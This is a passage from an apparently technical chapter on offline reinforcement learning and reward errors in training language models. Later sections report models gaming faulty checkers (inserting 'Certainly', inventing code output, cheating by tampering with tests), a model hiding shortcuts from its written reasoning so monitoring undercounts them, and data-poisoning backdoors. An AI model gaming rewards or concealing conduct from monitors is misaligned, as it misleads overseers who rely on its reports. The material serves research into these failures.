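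The same ratio appears in supervised learning as the weight pₜ(x)/pₛ(x) under covariate shift, and the same limit holds there. Unlike a classifier, which doesn't choose its inputs, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm determines the distribution d by choosing the policy, and that policy can favor the actions with the least training data.

### How an unseen action comes to look best

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called this problem extrapolation error. It arises in algorithms that learn a value Q(s, a) for each action by moving it towards the target

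r + γQ(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state in the record and a′ is the action that the current policy would take there. That action need not be the one in the record. For the robot, the error develops as follows:

1. A record shows the robot rolling from the lobby to the junction between the lift and the ramp. To compute the target, the algorithm needs the value of the best action at the junction.
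2. The network outputs a value for every action, including the ramp, which no record covers. That value is a guess from other records, and it may be too high or too low.
3. The policy learns to take the action with the highest value. It therefore ignores the ramp if the guess is too low and picks it if the guess is too high.
4. The inflated value enters the target for the step before, and from there it spreads back through the episode.
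5. The robot makes no trips during training, so no bad result on the ramp ever brings the value down.

Choosing the action with the highest estimated value is enough to turn random errors into overestimates. If ten actions are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest estimate is too high by 1.54 on average. When actions are continuous, such as the force a motor applies, many algorithms adjust the policy along the gradient of the estimated value. An attacker does much the same calculation to find the change to an image that most misleads a classifier, so this training in effect searches for inputs whose value the network overestimates.

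Fujimoto, Meger and Precup name two causes of error besides missing data. The data may include a risky action only once, when it happened to turn out well, which makes the action look safe. Training also weights each record equally, so the network becomes most accurate on situations that are common in the data, which the new policy may rarely encounter.

"Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration" reports tests of the DDPG algorithm on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In each test, an offline agent learned only from records of another agent's actions. The first dataset held a million steps from an agent that had acted with a lot of random noise, to give broad coverage. The second held a million steps from a trained expert. The third came from an agent that was still learning, and the offline agent trained alongside it on the same records with the same algorithm. In all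 three cases, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that had supplied the data, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. With expert data, it quickly learned to take actions that the expert never took.

The side-by-side test is the most informative because a poor dataset or a weak algorithm can't explain its result. The second agent had everything the first one had except the results of its own choices, and it did much worse in every trial. An overestimate can even be useful when an agent keeps acting, because the agent tries the action and finds out what it is worth.

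### Staying close to the data, and what it costs

The obvious remedy is to keep the policy near actions that the data contain. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup did this with BCQ, an algorithm that trains one network to propose actions like those in the data and another to pick the most valuable proposal after a small adjustment. BCQ reduces to imitation if it uses one proposal and no adjustment, and to ordinary value learning, with all its errors, if both are unlimited. They proved that, in a deterministic environment with complete trajectories, a simplified version does at least as well as the policy that gathered the data. In their experiments, BCQ was the only algorithm that matched or beat the data-gathering policy every time, though behavioural cloning did best on pure expert data. However, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that, with data from a single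 policy, the existing offline algorithms failed to outperform that policy.

Another remedy is pessimism, which means training the value function to underestimate actions that the data don't contain. Both methods have the same drawback. If the ramp is the fastest route but nobody recorded a trip on it, a robot trained with either method will keep taking the lift.

Pessimism may also affect how well a policy performs in new contexts. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that the pattern of pessimism matters more than the amount. In their experiment, a simulated arm had to reach the centre of a circle. Its shoulder was at one of four points on the circle in training and could be anywhere on the circle in the test. The correct movement was the same from every position, apart from the rotation. When the pessimism was also the same from every position, the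 test return was 0.99 out of about 1, even if some values were too low by 10. When the pessimism varied between positions, the test return was 0.68 if the largest underestimate was 1 and 0.23 if it was 10, though in the last case the training return had also fallen to 0.51.

Real data are rarely spread so evenly. Trained on records from only one shoulder position, an offline algorithm called IQL had a test return of 0.49 with expert data and 0.32 with poor data. Weltevrede and colleagues then penalized the policy network for giving different outputs for rotated copies of a scene, which raised the returns to 0.98 and 0.85. This method fills gaps without new data, but someone has to know the symmetry in advance, and the test covered only one simulated arm.

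### Size, quality and diversity

Offline datasets differ in the quality and breadth of the behaviour they record, and the two often conflict. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes expert data as good but narrow, random data as broad but low in reward, and the logs of working networks as safe but conservative.

*The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta et al., 2024) tested the effects of dataset size and diversity separately in the 16 Procgen games. With 200 training levels, increasing the dataset from 1 million to 10 million steps raised scores only slightly, and the gap between scores on training and new levels stayed about the same. Keeping the dataset at 1 million steps but drawing it from more levels, up to 100,000, substantially raised scores on new levels and hardly changed scores on training levels. With 100,000 levels, the dataset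 averaged only ten steps per level. This matches the CoinRun result that the number of training levels limits what an agent can learn about new ones. However, the added levels may not account for the whole improvement, because the agents that supplied the data had also trained on the larger sets of levels, and their behaviour may have been easier to generalize from.

Behavioural cloning also beat every offline reinforcement learning method on new levels, even when half the data came from an agent only half as good as the expert. All the offline methods did worse than PPO, which gathers its own data. When agents were trained on mixed data from a single level and tested on that same level, offline reinforcement learning matched or beat cloning in most games, as earlier research had found. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) reports that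 offline reinforcement learning tends to beat imitation when poor data are abundant, because it can give bad actions less weight.

In several experiments, broad data worked better than good data. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (Andres, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) used recorded trajectories to prepare or assist agents that then trained online. In two Procgen games, the diversity of the trajectories mattered more than their quality. In *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026), performance in a maze fell steadily as expert data replaced random data. However, that experiment scored a method on finding many different good behaviours, so one would expect varied data to help.

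Other results suggest instead that data quality can matter more than breadth. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) found that thin coverage of low-reward regions did little harm, while data from very poor trajectories clearly lowered performance. In a simulated warehouse with several robots, *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that better trajectories improved results on the training tasks but barely helped on new ones, and that the worst trajectories gave the worst results on both. These findings are compatible if breadth helps mainly in the regions a good policy would visit, since a robot that wanders aimlessly may cover much of the floor without completing a delivery.

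### Which part of the system fails

Researchers had usually blamed the value function when offline reinforcement learning performed poorly. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation against two others. The method that turns values into a policy might make poor use of the value function, or the policy might fail in states that the data don't cover. In 15,488 runs, they separately varied the amount of data used to train the value function and the policy.

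How the policy was derived often mattered more than how values were learned. On a simulated walker with exploratory data, a policy that copied recorded actions, giving more weight to the valuable ones, scored 99. A policy that followed the gradient of the same kind of value function, with a penalty for straying from the data, scored 191. Weighted copying can waste most of the data because the weights are exponential, so a record with a weight of e¹⁰ counts nearly 3,000 times as much as one with a weight of e². The method of learning values mattered more only in a large maze with rare rewards.

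Researchers measured a policy's error, meaning how far its actions were from those of a near-optimal policy, on three sets of states: the training data, held-out data from the same source, and the states that the policy itself reached. They then let the offline agents continue training by trial and error. In many tasks, performance improved and the error on the policy's own states fell, while the other two errors stayed flat. Testing only on held-out data, as is standard in supervised learning, would have missed the improvement. The policy was already about as good as it would get on states from that source and was failing on others.

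Adding random noise to an expert's actions during data collection also generally helped, because the worse actions led to a wider range of states. Park and colleagues therefore advise collecting broad data, particularly around the states a good policy is likely to visit.

A year later, many of the same researchers studied what happens when the data has adequate coverage. For *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), they generated up to a billion steps per task, a thousand times the usual amount, for long simulated tasks such as rearranging eight cubes. None of four standard methods solved all four tasks, and all four failed completely on the cube task. Networks with up to 591 million parameters did not solve the problem either. Missing data is unlikely to be the main reason for the failures, because the data covered easier versions with fewer objects, and other methods made progress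 on the hard tasks with the same data.

They explain that each value estimate is the target for the one before it, so errors accumulate over a long task. They tested this on a simulated combination lock, where every wrong action sends the agent back to the start. As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 steps, an algorithm that passed values back one step at a time got worse faster than one that passed them back 64 steps at a time. Predicting the next word of a text involves no such chain of estimates. The value function is therefore a bottleneck in long tasks, even though the 2024 experiments often found the limit elsewhere. But shortening the chain is also risky. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that learning from fixed-length segments can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even with unlimited data.

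### What a language model can reach from its starting point

Language models usually generate fresh answers during reinforcement learning, so their data are not fixed. But training can only reward an answer that the model has produced. If a correct answer has probability p, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, point out that the model needs 1/p attempts on average to produce one. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is

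1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 0.8 percent in 8 attempts and 6.2 percent in 64. GRPO, a common algorithm for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), compares each answer's reward with the average for the same prompt. When all the answers fail or all succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A useful prompt therefore has to be neither too hard nor too easy for the current model.

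More attempts help only up to a point. Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model that initially averaged 40.2 percent on five mathematics benchmarks. Training with 8 attempts per prompt raised the average to 45.4 percent, and 32 attempts raised it to 48.7 percent, but 64 attempts raised it only to 45.1 percent. They then added short hints, such as the name of a theorem, to some of the training prompts to push the model towards methods it would rarely try. With these hints, 8 attempts were enough to reach 48.9 percent.

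In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) controlled the starting probability directly. The task was to produce a particular film quote, and the reward was 1 if the output contained it and 0 otherwise, apart from a length penalty. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned some copies of each model to make the quote more likely and others to suppress it. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 outputs that contained the quote before and after reinforcement learning.

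| Model | Unmodified, before | Unmodified, after | Primed, before | Primed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 42.8 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52 | 99.9 | 28.75 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48 | 10.0 | 14.04 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31 | 0.71 | 7.96 | 92.5 |

The suppressed copies began at zero and stayed there. The largest model failed when unmodified, while a primed model a fifth of its size succeeded, so the starting probability mattered more than size. The unmodified Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.48 to 10 percent, a twentyfold increase, although Clay and colleagues describe it as failing entirely. The boundary between failure and success is therefore more gradual than they suggest.

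### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

These results bear on a 2025 claim by Yue and colleagues that RLVR mostly makes a model better at finding answers it could already produce. According to Clay and colleagues' summary, Yue's team measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Trained models did better than their base models (the same models before reinforcement learning) when k was small, but the base models caught up as k grew. The overtrained model described earlier, which solved fewer problems in 256 attempts after more training, is consistent with this claim.

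Clay and colleagues reply that the limit comes from all-or-nothing rewards rather than reinforcement learning itself. They trained a model on one mathematics competition problem, which it initially solved in 3.9 percent of attempts. Rewarding only the correct final answer raised this to 10.2 percent. When another language model gave partial credit for five steps towards the solution, the rate reached 92.2 percent, and some of the solutions combined steps in new ways. Partial credit for outputs close to the film quote likewise brought Qwen3-1.7B to nearly 50 percent.

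This shows that a better reward can make a rare behaviour common, but it is weaker evidence that training can create an absent one. A model that succeeds in 3.9 percent of attempts has an over 99 percent chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, so by the pass@k measure the base model could already do it. In the copy where fine-tuning had suppressed the answer, partial credit rose to about 0.6, but the model never reached the right answer in 128 test attempts. Someone also had to know the steps of the solution to set up the partial credit. Still, game agents that start with random weights learn behaviour they had almost no chance of producing at first, so nothing in reinforcement learning rules out creating an absent behaviour in principle.

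### The choice of prompts

The prompts determine what the model practices. To isolate their effect, Clay and colleagues replaced the reward with random numbers unrelated to the quality of the answers. They trained OLMo 3, an open model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning, on either 100 mathematics prompts or 10,000 mixed ones. With the mathematics prompts, its score on school mathematics fell from 86 to about 32 percent, while general knowledge fell only from about 65 to 62 and instruction-following from about 79 to 77. With the mixed prompts, all three scores collapsed.

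Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with much stronger mathematics training, improved when it was trained with random rewards on mathematics prompts. With broad prompts, it gained little on one mathematics benchmark and got worse on another. Clay and colleagues conclude that narrow prompts strengthen the model's existing tendencies, which helps if those tendencies are good. The two sets of prompts also differed a hundredfold in size, so part of the effect could come from repetition. But the damage to OLMo 3 stayed mostly within the subject of the prompts, as one would expect if training changes a model mainly on the subjects it is trained on.

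### Measuring coverage

In a small problem, one can count. Each record gets a weight w = d/μ, as in the reweighting for distribution shift, and the effective sample size is

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

In the log of 10,000 departures, the ten ramp trips each have a weight of 1,000 and the rest have a weight of zero. The effective sample size for evaluating the new policy is therefore 10.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the effective sample size with two other measures in a worked example on a 10-by-10 grid. The 99th percentile of the weights is high if a few records dominate, and the leverage score is high if the policy depends on combinations of features that are rare in the data. A dataset of 5,000 random episodes failed all three checks. Adding 200 episodes from a slightly randomized version of the new policy tripled the effective sample size to 312 and cut the 99th percentile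 to a fifth of its previous value, and the dataset then passed.

Counting records doesn't work when states have many dimensions. Hopper's state has 11 numbers and its action has three. Dividing the range of each number into ten intervals gives 10¹⁴ cells, and a million records can fill at most one in 100 million of them. With camera images, practically every state is new, so counts can't be used to estimate the ratio d/μ. Most of the empty cells don't matter, because the robot would never reach them or because the network generalizes correctly from their neighbours. Identifying the ones that matter requires a measure of similarity, which usually comes from features a network has learned. If those features don't distinguish wet floors from dry ones, the absence of wet floors from a dataset won't show up as a gap.

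Researchers can calculate the exact probability that a language model gives any single answer, but a correct solution can take too many forms to list, so they estimate the total probability of a correct solution by sampling. If none of 128 samples is correct, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If none of 10,000 is correct, the limit is 0.03 percent. A model that solves a problem once in 5,000 attempts on average has a 97 percent chance of failing all 128, and its results will then be identical to those of a model that can't solve the problem at all.

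## Wrong labels, wrong rewards and tampered data

Data can cover every situation a policy will meet and still be wrong about what happened there. Suppose a sensor at each desk detects whether the delivery robot's parcel has arrived. If the sensor misses a parcel, or registers a dropped coat as one, the robot gets a wrong reward, much as a classifier gets a wrong label when an annotator labels a wolf as a dog. Reward noise and label noise work in the same way as long as the mistakes are random, but when the mistakes depend on what the learner does, a reinforcement learner can learn to cause them.

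### Random mistakes keep the order of actions

Let the true reward be 1 or 0, and suppose the sensor flips it with probability p, whatever the robot did. If action a succeeds with probability q(a), the average recorded reward is

(1 − p) q(a) + p (1 − q(a)) = p + (1 − 2p) q(a)

When one action is compared with another, the p in front cancels:

recorded difference = (1 − 2p) (q(a) − q(b))

For any p below one half, the factor 1 − 2p is positive, so the better action still has the higher average.

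Say the robot succeeds on 90 percent of its trips by the lift and 60 percent by the ramp. With p = 0.2, the recorded rates are 74 and 56 percent. The difference shrinks from 30 points to 18, which is 0.6 × 30, but the lift still looks better. Telling the two routes apart with the same confidence takes about 3.7 times as many trips, because the difference is smaller and the records vary more. At p = 0.5 both recorded rates are 50 percent, and at higher values of p the ramp looks better.

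The same factor applies to labels. If an input's correct label is 1 with probability η, random flipping changes that probability to p + (1 − 2p)η, which is above one half exactly when η is, so the best classifier given enough data is the same as before. But a flexible network can memorize the wrong labels if it has too little data, as the networks trained on random CIFAR-10 labels did.

If the sensor wrongly accepts failures at one rate (false positives) and wrongly rejects successes at another (false negatives), the factor becomes

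J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

### Mistakes that depend on the action

Now suppose the sensor is perfect for lift trips but records 80 percent of failed ramp trips as successes, perhaps because the robot drops its parcels near the sensor when it comes that way. The ramp's recorded success rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 92 percent, which puts it above the lift's 90 percent and reverses the true order. This happens even though, if the robot uses both routes equally, 16 percent of its records are wrong, compared with 20 percent in the random case.

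A classifier trained on systematically wrong labels also learns the wrong thing, but the number of wrong labels in its training set is fixed. The robot collects more wrong records as it learns to favour the ramp, where they are more common. By the time it uses only the ramp, the share of wrong records has doubled from 16 to 32 percent. Its recorded success rate has risen from 91 to 92 percent, while its true rate has fallen from 75 to 60 percent.

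### How often checkers are wrong

In RLVR, the sensor is a program that checks answers. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of such programs and found that the direction of a program's mistakes depends largely on what it checks.

Programs that compare a mathematical answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. For example, a program that compares text may reject "0.5" when the key is "1/2". In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5 percent were correct. In another, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the same set of rewritten correct answers, so a software setting can matter as much as the data.

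Programs that grade code by running tests mostly err by accepting wrong code, because no finite set of tests covers every case. An automated search found wrong repairs that passed all the tests for 28.5 percent of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. Language models used as judges also tend to accept wrong answers, and some approve an answer that consists of a single colon.

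### Experiments with random errors

Researchers can test how much random error training can tolerate by flipping rewards on purpose. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) first worked out how such errors should affect GRPO, the algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for its prompt. In their analysis, the model learns if J is positive, drifts if it is zero and unlearns if it is negative. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with errors added to the rewards, five times for each setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of the held-out problems.

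| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction matches the theory in every row. The paper's title suggests something stronger, that noise changes only how fast the model learns and not the accuracy it finally reaches. That is unproved, because the noisy runs were still behind the clean one when training stopped. It also applies only to training without a penalty for moving away from the original model. Many developers use such a penalty, and Rad and colleagues' equations predict that final accuracy then depends on J.

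Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested whether the grouping of reward errors matters. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming tasks, with eight answers per task. When they reversed the rewards of all eight answers together 20 percent of the time, the final score stayed within 1 point of the score from training without errors, though the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −2.9 to +1.8 points. Reversing the rewards of single answers did more harm. At a 10 percent error rate, it gave a final score of 0.863, compared with 0.883 for reversing whole groups and 0.884 for no errors, although the 0.863 is based on only two runs.

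GRPO compares answers within a group, which helps explain this. If all eight answers are wrong, reversing all their rewards leaves them equal, so the model still learns nothing from them. But if each reward flips separately with a probability of 10 percent, there is a 57 percent chance that at least one wrong answer is rewarded as correct. If exactly one is, GRPO's scaling gives it an advantage of √7, or 2.65, and the model learns to repeat it. Which answer gets rewarded is random, so these updates cancel out over a long training run, but they add a lot of noise to a short one.

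Models also differ in how well they tolerate wrong rewards. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 75.9 percent on MATH-500, the 500 MATH test problems, with clean rewards and 72.0 percent after the experimenters reversed the rewards for 40 percent of the questions. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30 percent, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that level, where J is 0.4.

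### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

All those errors were random. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) instead gave the checker consistent faults in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. The task was to add and subtract decimal numbers, so they always knew the true answer. The table gives the percentage of new problems each model solved after training.

| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
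|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Consistent rejection did little damage because the models learned to avoid whatever got answers rejected. When the checker rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

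Consistent acceptance was much worse. With "Certainly", the models put the word at the start and then mostly reasoned correctly, but nearly every answer then earned the reward, so the reward no longer pushed them to improve. With "python", they wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output.

The two words differ in how answers containing them compared with other answers at the start of training. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the answers that contain a given phrase. If a phrase is common and its conditional advantage is negative, rewarding it teaches the model a bad habit and performance collapses. If the conditional advantage is positive, performance levels off too early. A rare phrase with a negative value usually has no effect, because the model stops using it before the faulty reward can reinforce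 it. One model in their tests never wrote "python" during training, so the faulty reward for that word did it no harm. Gaps in coverage can therefore protect a model from a bad reward, although they can also prevent it from finding a good answer.

The checker's error rate before training predicted little of this. A checker that accepted near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, made fewer errors at first than one that accepted both, but the models trained with it ended up worse. But when "python" earned a false reward only half the time, the models didn't learn to exploit it.

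These were artificial faults in an easy task, but Gupta and Joshi list similar outcomes with real checkers. In one case, a language model acting as judge rewarded the words "Thought Process:" so readily that they became 94 percent of the trained model's outputs. By the strict criterion, random reward noise carries over unchanged from supervised learning, because its cause, its effect on the average and the way to measure it are the same. Errors that the policy can trigger are an altered failure, because the policy makes them more common.

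### Wrong answer keys

Random flips are also a poor model of a wrong answer key, because a flipped reward may be right the next time the model tries the problem, but a wrong key stays wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) disputes earlier reports that models learn almost as well from wrong keys as from correct ones. One of these reports used mathematics problems whose keys were all supposed to be wrong, because they came from a model's own mistakes. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16.4 percent of the keys were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker hadn't recognized an equivalent form of the correct answer.

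After they removed those problems, training on the wrong keys led to a MATH-500 score 9 points lower than training on correct ones. Five modified algorithms, some designed to correct for noise, did no better than plain GRPO when half the keys were wrong. To study human mistakes, Zhu and Kang then took 600 examples from a popular dataset for turning questions into database queries, found errors in 372 and corrected them by hand. Models trained on the original examples were 5 to 12 percent less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

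This result contradicts the claim that wrong keys are nearly harmless, but not the 1 − 2p calculation, which doesn't cover wrong keys. If a problem's key is wrong, the checker rejects every correct answer and accepts at least one wrong one, so J is negative for that problem. The model trained entirely on wrong keys still beat its untrained version on single attempts, by about as much as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box as instructed. Training with a negative J should make a model worse at mathematics, so something other than the correctness of the rewards must have improved its score.

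### Models that improved with random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) had already tested extreme cases of this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five kinds of reward and measuring the change in its MATH-500 score after 300 steps. Correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, rewards for the model's own most common answer by 27.1, rewards for a known wrong answer by 24.1, rewards assigned by coin toss by 21.4, and rewards for any answer in a box by 13.8.

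Models from other families, Llama and OLMo2, mostly stayed level or got worse when trained with random or wrong rewards, though correct rewards did help them. Shao and colleagues therefore looked for something peculiar to the Qwen models, and found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code, even though it cannot run the code. Before training, it wrote code in 65 percent of its answers. It got 60.9 percent of those answers right, compared with 28.0 percent of the rest. After training with spurious rewards, it wrote code in over 90 percent of its answers.

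Writing code more often can explain only part of the gain. From these figures, the model's initial score works out to 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4 percent. If it wrote code every time and its accuracy with code stayed the same, it would score 60.9 percent, a gain of 11.5 points. Training with coin-toss rewards raised the score by 21.4 points, so the model must also have become more accurate when it wrote code, when it didn't, or both.

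Random rewards favour nothing on average, so it is puzzling that they can strengthen a model's habits. The revised version of *Spurious Rewards* proposes that the cause is clipping, a limit on how far one update can change the probability of a word. If an update can raise a probability by at most a fifth of its value, a word with a probability of 0.8 can gain 0.16, while one with a probability of 0.05 can gain only 0.01. Random rewards would then favour what the model already tends to do.

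Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated the size of this bias and concluded that it is too small to teach a model anything. They argue that clipping makes the model more decisive, which helps only under some conditions. They also found, contrary to Shao and colleagues, that random rewards improved Llama and QwQ models. The disagreement is unresolved because the studies used different prompts, settings and versions of the models.

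The effect of random rewards depends on the prompts. Clay and colleagues found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B on narrow mathematics prompts but had little effect or did harm on broad ones. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaces the mathematics questions with random text. Training with random rewards then had sharply different results depending on whether the text came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Apparently, the instruction alone brings out habits that random rewards can strengthen.

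### Test questions that the model had already seen

A simpler explanation for at least some of the gains is that the model had already seen the test questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 question and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 percent of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6 percent of the incomplete questions. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen's completion rate fell to zero. MATH-500 questions, many with their solutions, were very probably in the text on which Qwen was originally trained.

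Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and repeated the training on them. Correct rewards steadily improved the model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly destroyed the model's ability. They conclude that spurious rewards had only helped the model retrieve what it had memorized.

The memorization is well established, but the problems in the second experiment were not only unseen but also long calculations instead of competition questions. A habit that helps with competition questions might not help with long calculations, so the lack of a gain doesn't prove that memory was the whole cause. Shao and colleagues provide a closer comparison with AIME 2025, a set of competition questions written after their models' training data ended. Correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other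 rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Those changes are far smaller than on MATH-500, which supports Wu and colleagues, though AIME questions are also much harder.

Wu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen model scored much better without the standard chat format than with it. Much of the apparent gain from training came from the model getting used to the format, not from memory. Leaked test questions and unsuitable formats distort supervised results in the same way, but the distortion is easier to see in random-reward training because no one expects random rewards to teach a model algebra.

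### A penalty on written reasoning

A wrong reward can also come from penalizing the wrong text. Suppose developers want to discourage a language model from taking shortcuts but accidentally apply the penalty only to its written reasoning.

This error depends on the action, as with the ramp. A model loses reward for taking a shortcut only if it writes about it, so it earns more by not mentioning it. Suppose the model takes 20 shortcuts in 100 tasks and mentions 16 of them. If it still takes 20 after training but mentions only 4, anyone who monitors the run by counting admitted shortcuts will see a 75% fall, although the model's behaviour is no better.

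### Deliberately altered data

Attackers can choose the most harmful errors to introduce, so they may need far fewer than if the errors were accidental. They often try to plant a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a particular signal appears in its input.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 altered documents were enough to give models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters a simple backdoor during supervised training on text. For the largest model, that was 0.00016 percent of the training text. The number needed stayed about the same even though the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A safety rule that limits the percentage of bad data would therefore become weaker as datasets grow, because the same percentage would allow more bad documents.

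Training from human feedback has proved harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, altered some of the comparisons used to train a reward model. Altering half a percent made the reward model much less accurate when the signal was present, but it took about 5 percent for the backdoor to reliably reach the language model trained with it. The two results are not directly comparable, because the first backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, while the second had to make it comply with harmful requests in general.

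Bad examples in supervised training can also affect later reinforcement learning, even if nobody planted them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which six models first learned to imitate worked solutions, 1.2 percent of which cheated by tampering with the tests. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, two of the six began to cheat and their true performance collapsed. Of eight models trained without the imitation stage, two also learned to cheat, but their performance only levelled off.

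Adding good data may not make bad data less harmful. In principle, clean examples that contrast with the altered ones could teach a model when not to misbehave, making the attacker's signal a more informative cue for misbehavior. A suspicious dataset tested on its own could then seem safer than it would be when mixed with clean data.

### Measuring the errors

Adding errors at known rates, as Rad and colleagues did, is the cleanest way to find out how much error a training method can tolerate. It works equally well for labels and rewards, but the result applies only to the kind of error added. A method that tolerates 30 percent random flips may still fail when the errors come from one badly chosen keyword.

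People have to audit a dataset to find the errors already in it. Zhu and Kang began with 20 keys that were supposed to be wrong and found that 8, or 40 percent, were right. Their full check removed only 16.4 percent, so a sample of 20 can reveal a problem but can't reliably measure how common it is. They also examined 100 decisions by the language model that did most of the sorting and found no mistakes, which puts its error rate below about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence.

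Checkers can be tested without human judgement. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) starts from a known correct answer and rewrites it without changing its value. If the checker rejects the new version, that is a false negative. To find false positives, the paper changes the value and tests whether the checker accepts the result. This method covers only the rewrites someone has thought of, and a policy in training may produce others. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, and plotting a trusted score beside the reward. If the reward rises while the trusted score stalls or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the checker.

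When test questions have leaked, researchers need a test written after the model's training data ended. Such tests are often small. AIME 2025 has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. The gain of up to 4.5 points that Shao and colleagues saw on it from weak and spurious rewards is therefore little more than one question. Researchers can generate any number of problems like those of Wu and colleagues, but so far such problems test a much narrower skill.

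## Reward models trained by supervised learning

An automatic checker needs a known answer or a test it can run, and many requests, such as writing a letter of condolence, have neither. RLHF instead uses a reward model, which is trained by ordinary supervised learning on people's choices between pairs of answers. If the reward model occasionally scores a bad answer too highly, training the language model to maximize those scores can make such answers very common.

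### From comparisons to scores

For each prompt x, a person sees two answers and picks the better one. To turn these choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ over y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance, a lead of 1 point means 73 percent and a lead of 3 points means 95 percent. The reward model is usually a language model with an added output for the score. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the loss that training minimizes, averaged over all the comparisons:

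loss = log(1 + exp(r(x, y_rejected) − r(x, y_chosen)))

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the other answer, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score for a prompt would not change it. The usual test is accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred.

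The policy π then learns to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

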